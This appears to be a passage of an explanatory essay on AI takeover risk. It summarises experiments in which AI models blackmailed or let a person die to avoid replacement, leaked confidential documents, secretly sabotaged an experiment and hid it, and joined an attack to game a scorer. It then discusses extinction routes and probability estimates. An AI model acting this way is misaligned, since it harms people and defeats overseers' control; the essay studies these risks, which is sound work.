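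The models seem to have harmed Kyle as a means to an end. In control versions with no threat of replacement, none of them blackmailed him, whereas an AI that hated him might have exposed his affair anyway. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was that cancelling the alert was severe but would guarantee that it kept running. But Salib acknowledges that nobody knows how well such reasoning reflects what drives a model's choices.

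Goals other than staying in operation could also lead a model to misbehave. In another scenario, each model had been told to promote American industry, and its employer then changed direction. Nobody was threatening to replace the models, but all 16 leaked confidential documents to a competitor at least some of the time, at rates from 4% to 100%.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later reported evidence that Claude was role-playing. They think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't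 specifically about blackmail.

Both explanations could be true. Characters in thrillers often kill to save themselves, and a model playing one would reason much like a model that really wanted to survive. Kyle would suffocate in either case, but the difference matters for predicting what a more powerful AI would do. An AI that was only following the plot might behave differently in a situation that didn't resemble a thriller.

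Newer models do much better on the original tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios, the models refused or hedged. The paper suggests that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, since developers and models may already know the old ones.

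*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) introduced new scenarios. In one, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment because it would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project leader overrules the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Only one of the 11 other models interfered secretly, in one of its 20 runs. Most of the others sometimes interfered openly.

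If Gemini had a motive for deceiving people, it seems to have been to protect another AI. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also said that it might be in a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would in a real situation. In the 2025 experiments, models behaved less badly when they thought the situation was fake, which Salib takes as a reason to fear worse behaviour outside the laboratory. A model prone to drama might instead behave worse when it thinks the situation is fake.

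Evidence from a real attack avoids some of these doubts. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study of the attack by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study found that the agents most often joined to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This finding also relies on the agents' written reasoning, but it suggests that they were pursuing a score and not trying to make anyone suffer. Even without apparent malice, they harmed a company that had nothing to do with their task.

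### Whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried

Even an AI that wanted everyone dead would have to find a way to do it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether this was possible. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining three routes:

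| Route | What stands in the way | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't reach everyone or contaminate all farmland | Probably not extinction |
| Disease | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them too | Plausible, but very hard |
| Climate | Carbon dioxide alone would leave some places livable, so the AI would need much stronger greenhouse gases | Possible, if nobody stopped it |

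Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The climate route is less reassuring, because making the whole Earth uninhabitable would take a smaller mass of strong greenhouse gases than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. He says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

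An AI that already ruled the Earth would have a much easier task, because it would control the factories and laboratories and no longer need to hide. At first it might still depend on human workers, until it had enough robots to replace them. Intent would then be the only one of the four requirements left to meet.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that historical genocides show how easily a regime can kill a population it controls, even with simple technology. An AI that people could never overthrow would also have billions of years to kill everyone. Genocides have usually left survivors, but often because people escaped abroad or the killers lost a war. If an AI controlled the whole planet, people would have nowhere to flee and no outside army to rescue them. Isolated communities might outlast a plague, but they would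 be safe from the AI only until it searched for them.

Vermeer's claim that extinction couldn't happen by accident is also much weaker after a takeover, because it applies to an AI that has to get around human governments to carry out a plan. An AI with no one to stop it could build an industry that made the Earth too hot for people, even if it didn't want them dead.

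## How likely each outcome is judged to be

Several people who have argued about an AI's motives have also estimated the probability of what it would do. They had no past takeovers to base these estimates on, so the numbers are guesses. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* never knew how seriously to take such percentages, and Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, calls them low-effort and the topic very speculative. The numbers still help us see where people disagree, provided we know what each one is a probability of.

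### The published figures

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and thought it would kill everyone in two thirds of those cases. He later edited the comment to lower these figures. In his 2025 notes, he put the chance of extinction at about 25%, but he became a little more pessimistic again in a reply below the notes.

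Christiano wrote in the 2023 thread that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Matthew Barnett's figure of about 5% is for a different outcome, misaligned AI directly causing extinction, and assumes that transformative AI arrives this century. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

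Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that AI would kill everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* says their book claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "everyone dies". Soares has sometimes been more cautious, saying in 2023 that he wasn't arguing with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He calls the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (September 2026).

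Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that month put the unconditional probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says about 10% of the invited researchers replied and the analysis covered 1,580 people. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause either human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

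| Source | Condition | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Takeover | More than 99% of people die | 50%, later 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Takeover | Everyone dies | 33%, later lower |
| Greenblatt, later edit | Takeover | More than half of people die | 40% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover | Extinction within 300 years | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover | Average share of people who die | About 50% |
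| Greenblatt, later reply | Takeover | Industry kills more than half of people | About 35% |
| Greenblatt, later reply | Takeover | Something effectively like extinction | About 25% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | Billions die | About 50% |
| Barnett, undated | Transformative AI this century | Misaligned AI directly causes extinction | About 5% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superhuman AI built with present methods | Everyone dies | Near certainty |
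| Hubinger, 2026 | None | AI causes extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | None | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

### Why the figures can't be lined up

Barnett's 5% and Greenblatt's 25% might reflect the same view of what happens after a takeover, because Greenblatt's figure assumes a takeover and Barnett's does not. If Barnett thought transformative AI had a 20% chance of leading to a takeover, his 5% would mean that a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, which is Greenblatt's figure. If he put the chance of a takeover at 6%, his 5% would mean that more than four fifths did.

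Hubinger's figure raises the same problem. If he meant deaths after a takeover and agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow it, he would have to put the probability of a takeover within ten years at 40% or more. If he agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares instead, he would only have to put it at a little over 10%.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the overall risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it then takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (*p*₃), and that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and can't correct itself (*p*₄). The total is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. Someone who knew nothing and set all four at 50% would get 19%. Someone who was sure that AI would arrive, gave it an 80% chance of taking over, and set the last two at 10% would get 15%.

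These totals are close, but the first person expects doom in 75% of the cases in which an AI takes charge and the second in only 19%. Growiec and Prettner count an AI taking charge as a takeover even if its goals are good, so these percentages aren't comparable to Greenblatt's. They also count permanent disempowerment as doom, and they stress that the inputs are their own illustrative figures.

The estimates differ as much in the outcomes they cover as in the conditions they assume. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, at about 50% for doom. International Business Times reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate for AI killing everyone within a decade. The second figure covers only death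 and only ten years, so he may not have changed his mind. Growiec and Prettner also list Christiano at about 50% for doom, which is separate from his 50% for billions of deaths given a takeover. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him more recently as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That warning gives no number and isn't about deaths.

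We can learn little about what would follow a takeover from a joint question like the one AI Impacts asked. A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question, which people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered beforehand. The mean among AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the gap.

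A few polls have asked about death and loss of control separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control it. These are percentages of respondents, so their ratio, 84%, is not the public's estimate of the chance of death after a loss of control. Someone who calls both events "somewhat likely" may think one much more likely than the other.

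A small set of forum polls from December 2025, *quick polls on agi doom*, shows how much the wording can matter. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a question on what doom means didn't count disempowerment as doom. One participant gave disempowerment a 60% chance and catastrophe a much lower one, so that person's "P(doom)" would depend almost entirely on whether the term included disempowerment.

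Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. Forecasting contests also cannot penalize anyone for wrongly predicting survival, because no one would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction.

### How Greenblatt reaches one in four

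Greenblatt's 2025 estimate is the most useful of these because he shows most of his working. He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it.
2. He thinks such a motive would fail about 20% of the time, for example because the AI was impatient or locked in a race with others. That leaves a chance of about 70% that people have this protection and it works.
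3. He also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This lowers the failure rate to about 15% and raises the chance of protection to 72%.
4. Some AIs wouldn't want a rapid expansion, which helps a little more.

He estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged across all outcomes, about 30% of people die. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points to that average, and the other cases of mass death contribute 7, which implies that about 70% of people die in those cases. The remaining 7 or so points come from futures in which industry kills a smaller fraction.

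He then adds the other two causes:

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Active motives to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5% | About 25% |

The last row assumes that industry hasn't already caused extinction. The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding them slightly overstates the risk, because humanity can go extinct only once. If the three causes were independent, the total would be between 22% and 23%. The inputs are guesses, so the difference hardly matters.

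He estimates that 35% of people die on average in the 75% of cases without extinction. That adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll, bringing it to roughly half of humanity.

He doesn't show how he arrived at 35%, but we can roughly recover it from his other figures. Industry kills about 16% of people on average in futures where it doesn't cause extinction, and the takeover kills about 21% in futures where it doesn't. Active motives add perhaps 3%. If we count people who would have died from more than one cause only once, the combined toll is about 36%.

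Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from the AI's industrial expansion, but the takeover itself causes nearly as many deaths on average. A faint wish to spare people could prevent most of the industrial deaths without stopping an AI from killing people to take control. Whether or not someone accepts Greenblatt's arguments about kindness and payment, they could therefore agree with his estimate of deaths in the takeover or expect far more.

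One commenter expected more, because an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which is about two billion people. The commenter conceded that their information was probably out of date.

In a later reply, Greenblatt raised his figures for industry. He put the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad, at about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the second figure also covers only industry, as the wording suggests, and the other causes stay the same, the total risk of extinction rises to about a third. He didn't give a new total. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

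### What moves the estimate most

In the same reply, Greenblatt estimated separately how likely two reasons for sparing people were. He gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that something offered in return, by aliens or through acausal trade, would give it a reason to use that much.

If these two sources are independent, the chance that both are missing is 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16%, so at least one is present 84% of the time. If such a motive is enough to save people in 80% of those cases, they survive about 67% of the time. The remaining third is close to Greenblatt's own 35% estimate for mass death from industry.

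Now suppose that someone finds the idea of outside payment far-fetched and gives it only 5%. The chance that both sources are missing rises to 0.65 × 0.95, or about 62%. The motive is present 38% of the time, works 31% of the time, and fails in about 70% of cases. The table shows how the failure rate changes with other assumptions:

| AI cares by itself | Outside payment | Motives to spare people fail |
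|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 30% |
| 35% | 75% | 33% |
| 0% | 75% | 40% |
| 35% | 37.5% | 52% |
| 35% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |

The first row uses another of Greenblatt's guesses, a roughly 50% chance of slight kindness, which he gave elsewhere in the discussion. The last row is close to the view of a reader who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood's blog. That reader gave training a 1% chance of producing the right kind of care, acausal trade with humans elsewhere another 1%, and dealings with aliens 5% to 10%. Christiano's view is nearer the top of the table. He could imagine a chance as low as 50%, but not 10%, that an AI would care at all about the civilisation that made it, though he allowed that it might care in a hostile way.

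The answer depends most on outside payment, which is also the hardest part to check. Removing an AI's own concern entirely raises the failure rate from 33% to 40%, while removing nearly all outside payment more than doubles it. Researchers can look for signs of concern in present models, but they can't run an experiment on what distant civilisations would pay.

The calculation leaves out the conditions on Greenblatt's 75%, which assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody would offer more for some other outcome. If those conditions held only half the time, the chance of an effective trade would be 37.5%, and the motives would fail in about 52% of cases. The match with his 35% may therefore be partly luck.

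The two sources probably aren't independent either, and Greenblatt agrees that they are linked. If humans, after careful thought, wouldn't bother to rescue strangers in another world, we should expect less kindness from AIs and fewer outsiders willing to trade for human survival. If an AI cared about humans only in cases where outsiders would also make such a trade, at least one motive would be present 75% of the time, and the failure rate would be 40%.

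The 80% success rate is also the same for every motive, although a strong motive should work more often than a barely sufficient one. A failure needn't mean extinction, since an AI with no interest in people might also have no interest in expanding. In Greenblatt's 2025 figures, extinction accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points for mass death from industry. If that ratio held and the other causes stayed the same, lowering the figure for outside payment from 75% to 5% would raise the total risk of extinction from about 29% to about 51%. The 51% is probably too low, because Greenblatt expects that an all-powerful AI would kill everyone if it had no reason at all to spare them.

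### Surviving for how long

Most of these estimates treat survival as a yes-or-no outcome, though an AI that spared people at first would still have power over them a thousand years later. Greenblatt's estimate of extinction covers only the first 300 years.

Growiec and Prettner measure the continuing danger with a hazard rate, *m*, which is the risk of extinction per unit of time for people who are still alive. If *m* stays constant, the chance that humanity survives until time *t* is *e*^(−*mt*). With a hazard of 0.1% a year, that chance is about 90% after a century, 74% after three centuries, half after about 693 years, and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 years. The average time to extinction is 1/*m*, or 1,000 years.

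A constant annual risk of extinction, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. People can have a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk falls quickly enough. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, they would have an 87% chance of never dying out. If it doubled every century instead, their chance of having survived would fall to 50% after about 254 years.

Humanity is unlikely to survive in the long run if the yearly risk of extinction falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is always one divided by the number of years since the takeover, so that it is 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000. If humanity is still alive in year 100, it has a 10% chance of surviving to year 1,000 and a 1% chance of surviving to year 10,000.

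The risk of extinction might well fall as an AI grew richer and had less to fear from people. But Growiec and Prettner describe several ways in which extinction could come late. An AI might produce something people need, such as oxygen, only as a by-product it can't yet avoid. People would be safe until it invented a way to pursue its goals without that by-product. An AI might also stop working after people had forgotten how to run the machines that fed them.

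The side effects of growth could also build up. In one model that Growiec and Prettner discuss, the hazard rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. If people are still in charge, they can spend more on safety as they get richer and the danger grows. An AI that had fixed its goals before anyone noticed the danger might never increase that spending, and the hazard would then keep rising as the economy grew.

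An AI could also change its mind about people when it redesigned itself. Suppose each redesign had a one-in-a-million chance of removing whatever made it spare them. People would then have even odds of keeping that protection for about 69 million years if the AI redesigned itself once a century, or about 1,900 years if it did so every day.
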